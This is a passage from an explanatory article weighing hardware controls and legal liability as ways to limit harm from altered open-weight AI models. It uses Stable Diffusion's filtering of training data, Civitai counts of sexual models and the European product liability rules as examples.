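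Millions of existing chips also lack these features. Smuggling is another problem. American prosecutors broke up one network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older hardware and the threat to civil liberties. Buyers would object much as they did to the Clipper chip, because they would be paying for a device that reports on them or refuses their instructions. Hardware controls might one day restrict the largest models, but they are a poor way to stop people from altering small ones.

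### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability lets people publish but makes them pay damages if their carelessness contributes to harm. An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image tool used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". Companies that sell products based on altered models may also be liable under the European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

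Stable Diffusion shows why developers might need this incentive. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual models and images linked to each version. They found at least 179,345 results for version 1, only 128 for version 2, and at least 300,000 for its successor, SDXL. Users complained about version 2, and the company appears to have relaxed the filtering afterwards. Liability would have given it a financial reason to resist those complaints.

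The counts exaggerate what the filter achieved, because many people went on using version 1. Liability for a new release has the same weakness, since it doesn't take old ones out of use. It also requires someone to prove which model an offender used, which is often impossible when the offender ran it at home. An anonymous person who uploads an altered model may have no money to pay damages, and the European rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

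Liability could also discourage the publishers who do the most for research. Ai2 gives its models away and could not absorb large damages as easily as Alibaba could. A court would have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard when every known safeguard for open weights can fail. It could ask whether the developer had tested an altered version of the model before release and acted on the result. A small developer could afford that test for a small model, but none of the developers of the ten video models reported running one.
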